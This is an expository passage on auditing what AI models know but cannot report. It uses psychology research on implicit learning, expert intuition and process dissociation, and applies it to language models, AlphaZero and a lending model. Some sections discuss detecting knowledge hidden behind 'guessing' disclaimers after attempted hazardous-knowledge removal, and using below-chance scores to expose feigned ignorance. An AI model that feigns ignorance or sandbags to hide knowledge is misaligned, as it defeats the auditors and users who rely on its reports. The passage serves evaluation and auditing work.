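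When an auditor tests a claim that a model has knowledge it can't report, the sensitivity criterion favours measuring the probability of "Yes", because a written answer discards most of the information in that probability. The claim is much stronger if even this probability is unrelated to accuracy. To decide whether users can rely on the model's warnings, the auditor should test the stated rating, because users see only the text. The probabilities protect users only if a developer with access to them uses them to hold back doubtful answers.

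The guessing criterion is useful in an audit even if a model says it is guessing only out of caution. Suppose the model whose developer tried to remove its hazardous chemistry knowledge calls every answer a guess, but gets far more than half of a long series of two-choice questions right. Then the developer has not removed the knowledge, and a user can ignore the disclaimer and use the answer.

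## Expert intuition and knowledge of why an answer is right

Confidence ratings can show whether people know that an answer is right, but not whether they know why. English speakers are sure that "red big dog" is wrong but can't name the rule it breaks. Experts often report being similarly sure of a decision without being able to explain it, and psychologists have tried to find out what those decisions depend on. One way to check a proposed explanation is to teach it to someone else and see whether they improve. Researchers have tried a version of this with a chess program that has no language.

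### Judgment knowledge and structural knowledge

In *Conscious versus unconscious learning of structure*, Dienes distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that a person may have when sorting letter strings. Judgment knowledge is knowledge that a particular item fits the pattern, such as knowing that MTTVX is legal. Structural knowledge is knowledge of the pattern that makes the item right, such as knowing that a string can start with M. People use structural knowledge to reach a judgment, but they may be aware only of the judgment.

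Confidence ratings, bets and the guessing criterion all concern judgment knowledge. Suppose a volunteer is always right when she says she is sure and at chance when she says she is guessing. By those measures she is fully aware of what she knows, but she may be unable to state any of the rules.

To measure awareness of structural knowledge as well, Dienes and Scott, in *Measuring unconscious knowledge* (2005), had people choose a basis for every answer:

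| Basis | Aware that the answer is right? | Aware of why? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess (might as well have flipped a coin) | No | No |
| Intuition (some confidence, but no idea why) | Yes | No |
| Rules (learned in training, and the person could state them) | Yes | Yes |
| Memory (of a studied string or part of one) | Yes | Yes |

A row counts as evidence of knowledge only if people beat chance on its answers. People could also choose an option for knowledge from before the experiment, but hardly anyone did.

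### The basis of each answer

In the first experiment, 25 people copied out 18 strings from one of two grammars. They then sorted 58 strings twice. Half came from each grammar, so strings that were legal for one group were illegal for the other. A general preference for certain letter patterns therefore couldn't raise the average score. The two grammars also used the same opening pairs and final letters, so people couldn't succeed just by learning how strings begin and end.

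People sorted 64% of the strings correctly. They attributed 81% of their answers to guessing or intuition and 19% to rules or memory. Only 15 people gave both kinds of answer on both passes. They were right 65% of the time when they cited guessing or intuition and 76% when they cited rules or memory. So most of what people had learned was structural knowledge they didn't think they could explain.

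Answers that people called intuition were not significantly more accurate than those they called guesses, so the experiment doesn't show that their confidence was accurate. In a second experiment, 80 people also rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Their ratings averaged 69% when they were right and 66% when they were wrong, or about 68% overall. They sorted 66% correctly, so they knew roughly how well they were doing overall but could barely tell which answers were right. Native speakers judging their own language are a much better example of being rightly confident without knowing why.

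Two findings suggest that people were not choosing more or less at random when they said whether an answer came from a guess, intuition, rules or memory. In the first experiment, people who sorted a string wrongly on the basis of rules or memory were more likely to get it wrong again, as they would if they were applying a mistaken rule. This comparison involved only ten people. In the second experiment, some people searched for rules during training while calling out random numbers. Their accuracy on answers based on rules or memory was about 60%, compared with over 70% in the other conditions. Accuracy on guesses and intuitions was around 60% in every condition.

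But these proportions depend heavily on the procedure. In the second experiment, people in the condition most like the first experiment attributed 56% of their answers to guessing or intuition, compared with 81% in the first, though they sorted about as accurately. One difference was that they wrote each string from memory after it disappeared, instead of copying it while they could see it.

The researchers also never asked anyone who chose "rules" to state one. Dienes considers this an advantage, because people don't have to risk stating a wrong rule. In an audit it would be a serious weakness, because a model could answer "rules" even if it can't state the rule or doesn't follow it.

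### Chess masters and chick sexers

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a master, a strong club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a chess position, then asked them to reconstruct it. With positions of about 25 pieces from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise a great many familiar groups of pieces, and that these groups bring good moves to mind. This helps explain how a master can see a strong move at once, but it doesn't show that masters can't give reasons for their moves.

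Chick sexers, who sort day-old chicks so that egg producers can remove the males as early as possible, are a more extreme case. Professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often say they have no idea how they decide. One is said to have remarked, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, suspected that much of the skill of sexing chicks depended on one simple cue. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and had him circle the important part of each of 18 pictures. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. The researchers compared the bumps and saw that the males' were convex, while the females' were flat or concave.

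They then asked 36 students and academics to sort the same pictures. Half of them spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for. Everyone then sorted the pictures again in a different order. Five professionals also sorted them.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
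| Professionals | 72% | |

The novices hadn't become experts in a minute. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult cases, and the professionals couldn't press on the bump to see its shape more clearly, as they could with a live chick. The researchers had also worked out the rule from the same 18 pictures, so the rule may have fit those pictures unusually well.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. Before the instructions, novices and professionals largely found different pictures hard (a correlation of 0.21), but afterwards the novices mostly struggled with the same pictures as the professionals (0.82). This suggests that the professionals relied on the same cue as the instructed novices, although a picture that showed the bump misleadingly would have fooled anyone looking at its shape.

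Chick sexing is therefore a weaker example of inexpressible knowledge than it is reputed to be. Some of the sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and Carlson agreed when he saw a sketch of the difference. But none of them remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked the results.

Horsey argues that experts who seem to recognise something as a whole are usually relying on specific cues without noticing. Most people feel that they read a whole word at a glance, for example, but readers asked whether "rows" was a flower often said yes. They had evidently converted the letters into sounds on the way to the meaning.

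### When intuition deserves trust

An expert who can't explain a judgment may still be right, so other people need a way to decide when to rely on it. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other experts at work, together agreed on two conditions. The expert's environment must contain cues that reliably predict the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. They didn't think the expert's confidence was enough, because people can be very confident in fields where nobody predicts well.

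Chick sexers meet both conditions. The shape of the bump is a reliable cue, and experts checked trainees' work. Professionals settled disagreements by cutting the chick open. One hatchery paid a cent for each correct answer and deducted 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything.

An auditor can apply the same conditions to a system's training. A chess program that learns by playing itself gets the result of every game. The lending model in earlier examples might get much poorer feedback, because a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The model's judgments about similar applicants deserve less trust, even if its confidence is just as high.

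### Getting experts to explain what they do

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice and decide as they work. Biederman and Shiffrar's sessions with Carlson were a simple example. Klein and colleagues developed another of these methods, the critical decision method, in the 1980s. The interviewer asks an expert to recall a real incident in which their skill made a difference. After the expert tells the whole story, the interviewer goes back over it to establish the timeline and find the points where the expert could have acted differently. For each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed and expected, and what a beginner might have missed.

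Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this method in the early 1990s with nurses who cared for premature babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection, but tended to credit intuition or experience. When they talked through particular cases, they described specific signs, including some not in the medical literature.

Experts can leave out a great deal when they explain a task. In 2012 the psychologist Richard Clark and colleagues reported that surgeons who described from memory how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. A cognitive task analysis interview with a single surgeon produced a much fuller account. Much of the missing knowledge was therefore reportable, but asking for a description was not a sensitive enough method to bring it out.

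Detailed questions can also lead experts to invent reasons. An explanation that sounds right to an expert may not be what guided the decision, so it needs testing. Biederman and Shiffrar tested their explanation by giving it to novices and comparing the novices' mistakes with those of professionals. If the novices had improved but made quite different mistakes, the explanation would have been useful for sexing chicks but poor evidence of how professionals do it.

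### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers cannot interview AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the network had learned to represent many human chess concepts without seeing a human game.

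Researchers can look for a known concept by training a probe on chess positions that people have labelled, but this doesn't work for a concept that people don't have. Human concepts may also be hard to find in the parts of a network closest to its decisions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones.

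In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts without using human labels. They started with chess positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something that mattered in those positions.

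For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that distinguished the two. If $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations $t$ moves into the preferred sequence and $z_t^{-}$ for those in a worse one, the direction $v$ is the solution to

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

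The constraint requires the preferred sequence to score at least as high on $v$ as the worse one at every step. In practice it also needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ favours a direction that involves few of the network's units. The researchers reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoided, such as losing a piece.

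Many of these directions applied to only one position or matched something people already knew, so the researchers filtered them. They first checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement that the earlier version rarely choose the right move eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

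The researchers then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed another 27.1%. This measures novelty only indirectly. A concept could pass because people rarely reach the positions where it applies, even if they would understand it.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

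| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle from the first set, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without that advance, White would have been losing.

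All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Gains and losses come in whole puzzles, so the usual calculation across the 13 concepts can't give a standard error below about 0.32 for this pattern of results. At that minimum, the 95% interval would run from 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles, which only narrowly excludes zero.

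The study also had no comparison group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, the players may simply have learned to look for strange, patient moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think that players this experienced would have been looking for unusual ideas anyway. The researchers could have tested this by having each player study one concept and then solve puzzles on both that concept and another. Equal improvement on both would mean the players had learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

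The low scores at the start also don't prove that the players didn't know the ideas. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but misjudged it and chose a different one.

Even if the players did learn the concepts, nobody has fully put them into words. The researchers say the concept behind the bishop puzzle involves using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but that this description may not capture the whole idea. The players may have acquired the same kind of knowledge that people get from studying letter strings. If so, they would recognise the right move without knowing what the puzzles had in common.

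### Auditing a system's reasons

Suppose the lending model predicts accurately which applicants will repay, and is right more often when it is more confident. It then has good judgment knowledge about those applicants. When the auditor asks for its reasons, its answer lists income and existing debts but leaves out postcodes, which also affect its decisions. This omission can do harm even though the model is accurate, because the law may forbid the lender to use postcodes, or the predictions may fail when a neighbourhood changes.

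The auditor can test the stated reasons by giving them to another person or model who hasn't seen the lending model's decisions, and asking them to decide new applications. Their decisions might match the lending model's on 90% of ordinary applications even if the model is using postcode, because people in richer postcodes tend to have higher incomes. The auditor should therefore include pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. The stated reasons imply the same decision for both applications in a pair, so if the lending model accepts one and rejects the other, its explanation has left something out.

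A system could also have good judgment knowledge about itself. A model might correctly predict which requests it will refuse, and be more confident when its predictions are right, without being able to identify the wording that makes it refuse. An auditor who checked only whether the model could predict its own behaviour would miss that inability. Early in training, the model that Atkinson and colleagues taught to choose for fictitious characters had a similar gap between its choices and its reports.

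An auditor could easily give Dienes and Scott's list of options to a language model, but one of their checks would need to change. They took repeated mistakes as a sign that people were applying a rule. A language model may repeat a mistake just because the prompt is identical, so the auditor would have to reword the question or change irrelevant details. When a model's output attributes an answer to a rule, the auditor should also ask for the rule and check whether it predicts the model's answers to new questions.

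If a network has no language, the auditor can try to teach its knowledge to a weaker network, as Schut and colleagues did before approaching the grandmasters. If the teaching works, the weaker network should improve more on the concept than it does after training on random examples. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the weaker network may lack the background to learn the concept. Success would show that the examples contain something learnable, but the auditor would still have to change the inputs one at a time to find out what it is.

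## Process dissociation and instructions to avoid using knowledge

Suppose an auditor tells the lending model from earlier examples to ignore applicants' postcodes, and its decisions still vary with postcode. Psychologists test for similar effects in people by asking them to use a piece of knowledge and then to avoid using it. If the knowledge still affects people's responses when they try to avoid using it, psychologists treat that effect as outside their control. In 1991 Larry Jacoby turned this comparison into a method called process dissociation. The method doesn't require people to describe what they know or rate their confidence, but it does require them to follow instructions, which makes the results hard to interpret when the subject is a language model.

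### Jacoby's case for opposing instructions

Jacoby thought that no task measures only one process. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, traces this view to experiments that Jacoby ran with Mark Dallas around 1980. Seeing a word repeatedly helped people recognise it later and identify it from a brief flash. Studying a word more deeply helped them recognise it but made little difference to identifying it. Recognition therefore seemed to draw partly on deliberate recollection and partly on an automatic sense of familiarity. If so, when someone picks a studied letter pair from a list, we can't tell from that answer alone whether they remember it or just find it familiar.

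Jacoby addressed this by creating situations where recollection and familiarity would lead to different answers. In an experiment published in 1989, people read 40 names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and then learned that none of them belonged to anyone famous. Later they judged whether various names were famous. Anyone who remembered reading a name knew to reject it. People who had given the list their full attention called these names famous less often than new names of unknown people. People who had been listening for particular digits while they read called them famous more often than the new names. The names seemed familiar to these readers, but they couldn't remember why. Conscious memory of the list would have reduced these errors, so it can't explain them.

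### Inclusion and exclusion

The 1991 method uses two opposing instructions to estimate how much each process contributes. In a common version, people study a word list that includes "stamp" and later complete word beginnings such as "sta–". Under the inclusion instruction, they should use a word from the list, or the first word that comes to mind if they can't remember one. Under the exclusion instruction, they should use a word that wasn't on the list.

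Let $R$ be the probability that someone recollects the studied word, and $A$ the probability that it comes to mind automatically. Under inclusion, people write "stamp" if they recollect it, or if they don't recollect it but it comes to mind anyway:

$$I = R + A(1 - R).$$

Under exclusion, they write "stamp" only if it comes to mind and they fail to recollect that it was on the list:

$$E = A(1 - R).$$

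Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $R$, and rearranging the second gives $A$:

$$R = I - E, \qquad A = \frac{E}{1 - R}.$$

Suppose people complete 70% of the word beginnings with studied words under inclusion and 30% under exclusion. Then $R = 0.70 - 0.30 = 0.40$ and $A = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50$. They recollect the studied word 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, it comes to mind half the time, which produces the 30% of answers under exclusion that they were trying to avoid.

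Some people would write "stamp" without ever seeing the list. If people who hadn't studied the words completed 35% of the beginnings with them, only 0.15 of the $A$ of 0.50 would come from studying. The exclusion score alone would hide this effect because, at 30%, it is below the 35% baseline. People would seem to have avoided the words, even though studying had made the words more likely to come to mind.

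If $R$ and $A$ measure different processes, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Balota cites a review of 20 studies in which $R$ differed by 0.24 on average, and $A$ by only 0.002, in comparisons such as full against divided attention or younger against older adults. However, *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that dividing attention and changing the mix of items on the test each changed the estimate of familiarity, though neither should affect a truly automatic process.

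### The independence assumption

The equations assume that a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person recollects it. Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman challenged this assumption in the 1990s. To see why it matters, suppose that the true values are always $R = 0.40$ and $A = 0.50$, and vary only how often both happen for the same word:

| | Both happen | $I$ | $E$ | Estimated $R$ | Estimated $A$ |
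|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Tend to happen together | 30% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Tend to happen separately | 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The estimate of $R$ is right every time, but the estimate of $A$ is too low if the two processes tend to occur together and too high if they tend to occur separately. If $c$ is how much more often both happen than independence predicts, then

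$$A_{\text{estimated}} = A - \frac{c}{1 - R}.$$

Curran and Hintzman found that giving people more time to study raised the estimate of $R$ but lowered the estimate of $A$. It would be odd if studying a word for longer made it less likely to come to mind. A positive correlation between the two processes could produce this result. If $R$ rises from 0.40 to 0.60 while $c$ stays at 0.10 and the true $A$ stays at 0.50, the estimate of $A$ falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

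Jacoby replied that Curran and Hintzman's instructions had probably led people to write down the first word that came to mind and then check whether they recognised it. With that strategy, people can recollect a word only after it has come to mind, so the processes can't be independent. Jacoby got the same results as Curran and Hintzman when he used their instructions, but got results consistent with independence when the instructions discouraged checking. The equations therefore depend on people doing the task in a particular way, and the scores alone may not show whether they did.

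Curran and Hintzman also found that estimates of $R$ and $A$ were correlated. Jacoby and Patrick Shrout answered that such correlations appear only when researchers pool different words or different people, while the independence assumption concerns one person's response to one word. But researchers usually have to pool answers to calculate $I$ and $E$. If some words are both easier to recollect and quicker to come to mind, the pooled estimate of $A$ will be too low even if the processes are independent for each word.

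### Sequences that people couldn't avoid

In 2001 Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans used the two instructions to study sequence learning, but compared the scores directly instead of calculating $R$ and $A$, so they didn't need the independence assumption. Twenty-four students followed a dot among four positions by pressing keys, 1,440 times in all. The dot followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions in which, as in Reed and Johnson's experiment, the last two positions determined the next. For half the students, the dot moved as soon as they pressed a key, and for the others it moved a quarter of a second later. Both groups slowed down when the sequence changed, so both had learned something about the original sequence.

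The researchers then revealed that there had been a pattern. They asked the students to make 96 key presses that resembled it, followed by 96 that avoided it. Each run of 96 contains 94 overlapping groups of three, and someone pressing keys at random without repeats would match the training sequence on about 31 of them. These are the averages when students were trying to avoid the sequence:

| | Groups from the training sequence | Groups from a sequence they hadn't practised |
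|---|---|---|
| No pause in training | 37.7 | 31.6 |
| Pause in training | 30.4 | 31.8 |

Students in the no-pause group kept producing parts of the sequence that they were trying to avoid. They also couldn't tell parts of it from parts of the other sequence in a recognition test. Curran, who had criticised the independence assumption, called the evidence compelling in *Implicit learning revealed by the method of opposition* (2001). But each group had only 12 students, and the difference between 37.7 and 31.6 was significant only on a one-sided test.

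In 2004 Leonora Wilkinson and David Shanks tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. Their participants produced more of the sequence when trying to produce it than when trying to avoid it, and in the second case they produced no more than the baseline. *Implicit sequence learning and conscious awareness* (Fu, Fu and Dienes, 2007) points out that this experiment had only about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. It also notes that Wilkinson and Shanks had offered participants money for doing well, while Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had not.

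Fu and colleagues trained 56 students in the same way and then told half of them that they could win 50 yuan. Only the students without this offer reproduced the sequence when trying to avoid it. People could therefore control some of the apparently uncontrollable knowledge if they tried harder.

Money didn't always help, however. In two further experiments, everyone could win money, but people still produced too much of the sequence if the dot had followed it only 75% of the time or if training had been short. They could avoid the sequence after 15 blocks of training but not after six. This fits Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez's theory that knowledge becomes strong enough to influence people's actions before it becomes strong enough for them to control.

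People who can't avoid producing a learned sequence may still have only one kind of knowledge about it. Shanks and colleagues proposed that people rely on a single sense of familiarity that varies randomly each time they consult it. Someone might fail to recognise a key as part of the sequence, then press it a moment later because it feels familiar. Fu and colleagues add that people will probably hold back a response only if they feel sure enough that it belongs to the sequence. Exclusion scores therefore depend on where people set this criterion, much as answers to "Did you see it?" do.

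Other researchers have adapted the method to calculate $R$ and $A$. Mong, McCabe and Clegg (2012), in *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation*, trained 46 students on two sequences, one after the other. Under inclusion, the students were to say "old" to parts of either sequence, and under exclusion, only to parts of the sequence from a specified half of the training. If a student remembered a sequence well but forgot which half it came from, the equations would count that memory as automatic. Mong and colleagues cite an argument that this is rare, but their exclusion test still requires students to remember when they learned each sequence, which they didn't need to know to press the keys.

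Barth, Stahl and Haider (2019) raise a more general problem in *Assumptions of the Process-Dissociation Procedure Are Violated in Implicit Sequence Learning*. These violations make estimates of $R$ and $A$ from sequence learning unreliable. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans's direct comparison is safer, though it still depends on people trying to follow the instruction.

### Control without knowing why

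People who can avoid a sequence may still be unable to describe it. Fu, Dienes and Fu (2009), in *Can unconscious knowledge allow control in sequence learning?*, trained 64 students for six or 15 blocks. The students then made two moves from the sequence and were told to choose a third that either followed the sequence or broke it. They earned one yuan for each correct choice. After each choice, they said whether it came from a guess, intuition, rules or memory, the options that Dienes and Scott had used with letter strings.

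After 15 blocks, students could control their answers whether they cited rules, memory or intuition. When they cited intuition, they knew which move came next and could choose or avoid it, but believed they had no idea why it was right. Process dissociation tests control over judgment knowledge, but does not show whether people are aware of the structural knowledge behind it.

Students showed no sign of control when they said they were guessing. This finding is weak because only 17 students in the 15-block group contributed to it, and each made just 12 choices under each instruction, spread over all the options. But Fu and colleagues cite two experiments with letter strings in which people who had learned two grammars could choose which one to apply while believing they were guessing.

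Knowledge can also be fully reportable but hard to control. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower when the word "blue" is printed in red ink, although they know what the word says and that they should ignore it. So an auditor who finds that a model can't stop using some information can't conclude that the model is unable to report it.

### Scores below chance

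Reliably avoiding the right answer also takes knowledge. Clinicians use this to check whether someone is feigning memory loss, for example to win compensation after an injury. The clinician might show the person 50 pictures, then pair each one with a new picture and ask which of the two they saw before. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who recognised 40% of the pictures, deliberately chose the wrong one in those pairs, and guessed on the rest would get about 15. The probability of scoring 15 or fewer by guessing alone is about 0.003.

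A score that low is strong evidence that the person recognised the pictures. A score at chance doesn't show that the memory loss is real, because few people who feign memory loss score below chance (Cacioli, 2026, *Below-Chance Blindness*). Clinicians therefore combine several tests.

Cacioli ran a pilot study to see whether the same reasoning would work for language models. Three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters answered exam questions with ten options each, in four subjects. When Cacioli gave them a vague instruction to do badly, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models mostly gave the same answers as before, so they largely ignored the instruction. When Cacioli asked for the answer least likely to be correct, the same two models scored clearly below chance, with one score as low as 2%.

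Those low scores show that the two models had information about the options and could use it on request, but not quite that they could identify the right answers. A model that could spot one absurd option out of ten would choose it as the least likely, and so never choose the right answer, even if it couldn't tell which of the other nine was right. The clinical test avoids this problem by giving only two options, so that rejecting one means choosing the other.

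A network can also score below chance without being told to avoid anything. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigates such a dip during a language model's training and identifies attention heads linked to copying. Replacing these heads made the correct name more probable. A mechanism that favours the wrong name can therefore lower a score without any strategy of avoiding the right one. A below-chance score is good evidence that a model's answers depend on relevant information, but it doesn't show that the model intends to hide what it knows.

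### Characters who use what they can't understand

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, October 2026) describes something close to an exclusion test, in which models speak as characters in games. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, near a character who doesn't know the language. A companion asks this character what the mechanics said. The model playing the character can translate the Spanish, but to stay in character it shouldn't use the content.

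Each scene had a twin in which the mechanics mentioned a different object and place. Zhang measured how often replies used a fact from their own scene, then subtracted how often they used a fact from the twin. A character who guesses "the warehouse" will be right in one scene and wrong in the other, so guesses cancel out. The unpractised sequence in Destrebecqz and Cleeremans's experiment controls for guessing in the same way.

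Eleven open-weight models, all with at most 40 billion parameters, used what was said in languages their characters didn't know. They did so 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The figure was 72 points for English speech that the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked directly whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes, but they used the speech just as often in the scenes where they had answered correctly. One reply described the character as unable to understand a word, then mentioned the parking lot from the conversation.

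The no-pause students seemed to use information automatically, but these models may not have. The prompt in the basic version listed only the languages that the character knew, so the model had to work out that it should hold something back. Adding a sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language reduced the use of foreign speech by 33 points. In a second version of the task, one model, Gemma-4-31B, didn't use unheard speech at all, but changing only the layout of the scene information raised the figure to 62 points. On a new set of scenes, the same change raised it from 0 to 96.

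The hidden fact and the restriction were the same in both layouts. The model could therefore withhold the fact, and the layout affected whether it did. In this respect the model is more like the students who avoided the sequence once money was at stake than like people who can't avoid it however hard they try.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely used the forbidden content. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, used foreign speech 26 points above the guessing baseline with little reasoning and 3 points above it with more. Giving a model only what its character could perceive also solved the problem. This works for information in the prompt, but an auditor can't use it to withhold knowledge a model acquired in training.

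### Automatic use or a missed instruction

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies Jacoby's equations to a language model. Among the closest work, *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) compares the kinds of explanation that three models gave in ordinary responses with those they could list when asked. That shows what a model can produce on request but tends to leave out otherwise, whereas process dissociation tests whether the model can stop using what it knows.

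Zhang's results show one difficulty with the equations. In the scenes where Claude Sonnet 5.5's character did understand the language, the model used the speech 100% of the time, so we could set $I = 1$. With little reasoning, $E = 0.26$, which gives $R = 0.74$ and $A = 0.26 / 0.26 = 1$. With more reasoning, $E = 0.03$, which gives $R = 0.97$ and $A = 0.03 / 0.03 = 1$. The influence looks completely automatic in both cases, although the model had almost stopped using the information in the second. $A$ equals 1 whenever the inclusion score is perfect, because $1 - R$ then equals $E$. This problem will be common when the answer is in the prompt.

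The equations also assume that the subject tries to follow both instructions. Suppose a model can deliberately use a piece of knowledge on 90% of questions and has no automatic tendency to use it, so the true values are $R = 0.90$ and $A = 0$. If the model ignores the exclusion instruction 30% of the time, its scores will be $I = 0.90$ and $E = 0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.27$. The equations then give

$$R = 0.90 - 0.27 = 0.63, \qquad A = \frac{0.27}{0.37} \approx 0.73.$$

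If a model ignores the instruction to avoid using some knowledge, that knowledge will look mostly automatic, even if the model could control it perfectly. A person might ignore the instruction out of boredom, and experimenters can offer money to prevent that. A model might ignore it because the instruction is far back in a long prompt or conflicts with another one, or because training has taught the model to give the most helpful answer it can.

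The auditor can check for this by giving the model the same instruction about something else. If the lending model's decisions still vary with postcode after the auditor tells it to ignore postcodes, the auditor can tell it to ignore income instead, using pairs of applications that differ only in income. If income still affects the decisions, the model is probably bad at following such instructions in general. If it doesn't, there is better evidence that the model has trouble controlling its use of postcodes in particular. The auditor should also repeat the test with different wordings and layouts, given how much these mattered in Zhang's study.

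An auditor doesn't always need to know the cause. If a lender plans to rely on the instruction "ignore the applicant's postcode" to protect applicants, the auditor only needs to show that decisions still vary with postcode when the prompt includes that instruction.

### Networks that take no instructions

An auditor can't run an exclusion test on a chess network, because there is no way to tell the network to avoid using what it knows. A separate program could play the network's lowest-rated move, but then the program would be doing the avoiding. Retraining the network to choose bad moves would produce a different network and wouldn't show whether the original could control its knowledge.

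Models of human sequence learning face the same difficulty. Fu and colleagues mention a 2003 simulation in which Destrebecqz and Cleeremans used a recurrent network, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Under exclusion, the network only sometimes reproduced the sequence above the baseline, as the no-pause students had. Such a network doesn't understand instructions, so its designers have to decide what an instruction to avoid the sequence would change, and the exclusion score partly reflects that decision.

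Researchers can sometimes create opposition through the inputs instead. Stephen Lindsay and Jacoby did this with the Stroop task, treating words that matched their ink colour as the inclusion condition and words that didn't as the exclusion condition. According to Balota, their estimate of the word's influence fell from 0.56 to 0.30 when most of the words didn't match, while the estimate for colour hardly changed. A researcher could similarly give an image classifier some pictures in which shape and texture indicate the same animal and others in which they indicate different ones. The results would show how much each cue affects the classifier's answers. But unlike people in the Stroop task, who try to ignore the word, the classifier isn't trying to ignore either cue, so the results couldn't show whether it was able to.

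## What a null result can show, with a worked audit

Several claims in earlier sections depend on a null result, meaning a score that doesn't differ significantly from chance. Reed and Johnson, for example, concluded that people had learned a sequence unconsciously because they couldn't recognise parts of it. An auditor who reports that a model has lost its hazardous chemistry knowledge relies on the same kind of result. The knowledge may be absent, or the test may have been too weak to detect it. Psychologists have identified several ways weak tests lead to false conclusions, and have worked out how to design tests whose null results are informative.

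### Small samples and faint recognition

In contextual cueing experiments, people search a screen for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements repeat, and people gradually get faster at finding the T in those. Afterwards the experimenter usually mixes the repeated arrangements with new ones and asks which are familiar. If people do no better than chance, the experimenter calls their learning implicit.

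Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 181 of these awareness tests from 73 studies. People's scores did not differ significantly from chance in 78.5% of the tests. The other 21.5% gave a significant result, compared with the roughly 5% expected by luck if nobody had recognised anything. Scores were above chance, significantly or not, in two-thirds of the experiments.

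The likely explanation is low statistical power (the probability that a test detects a real effect). Vadillo and colleagues estimated from the 96 tests with enough published detail that people's recognition was on average 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The median test had 16 participants, which gives it a power of about 21%, almost exactly the share of tests that were significant. An experimenter would need 84 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, or 66 with a one-sided test.

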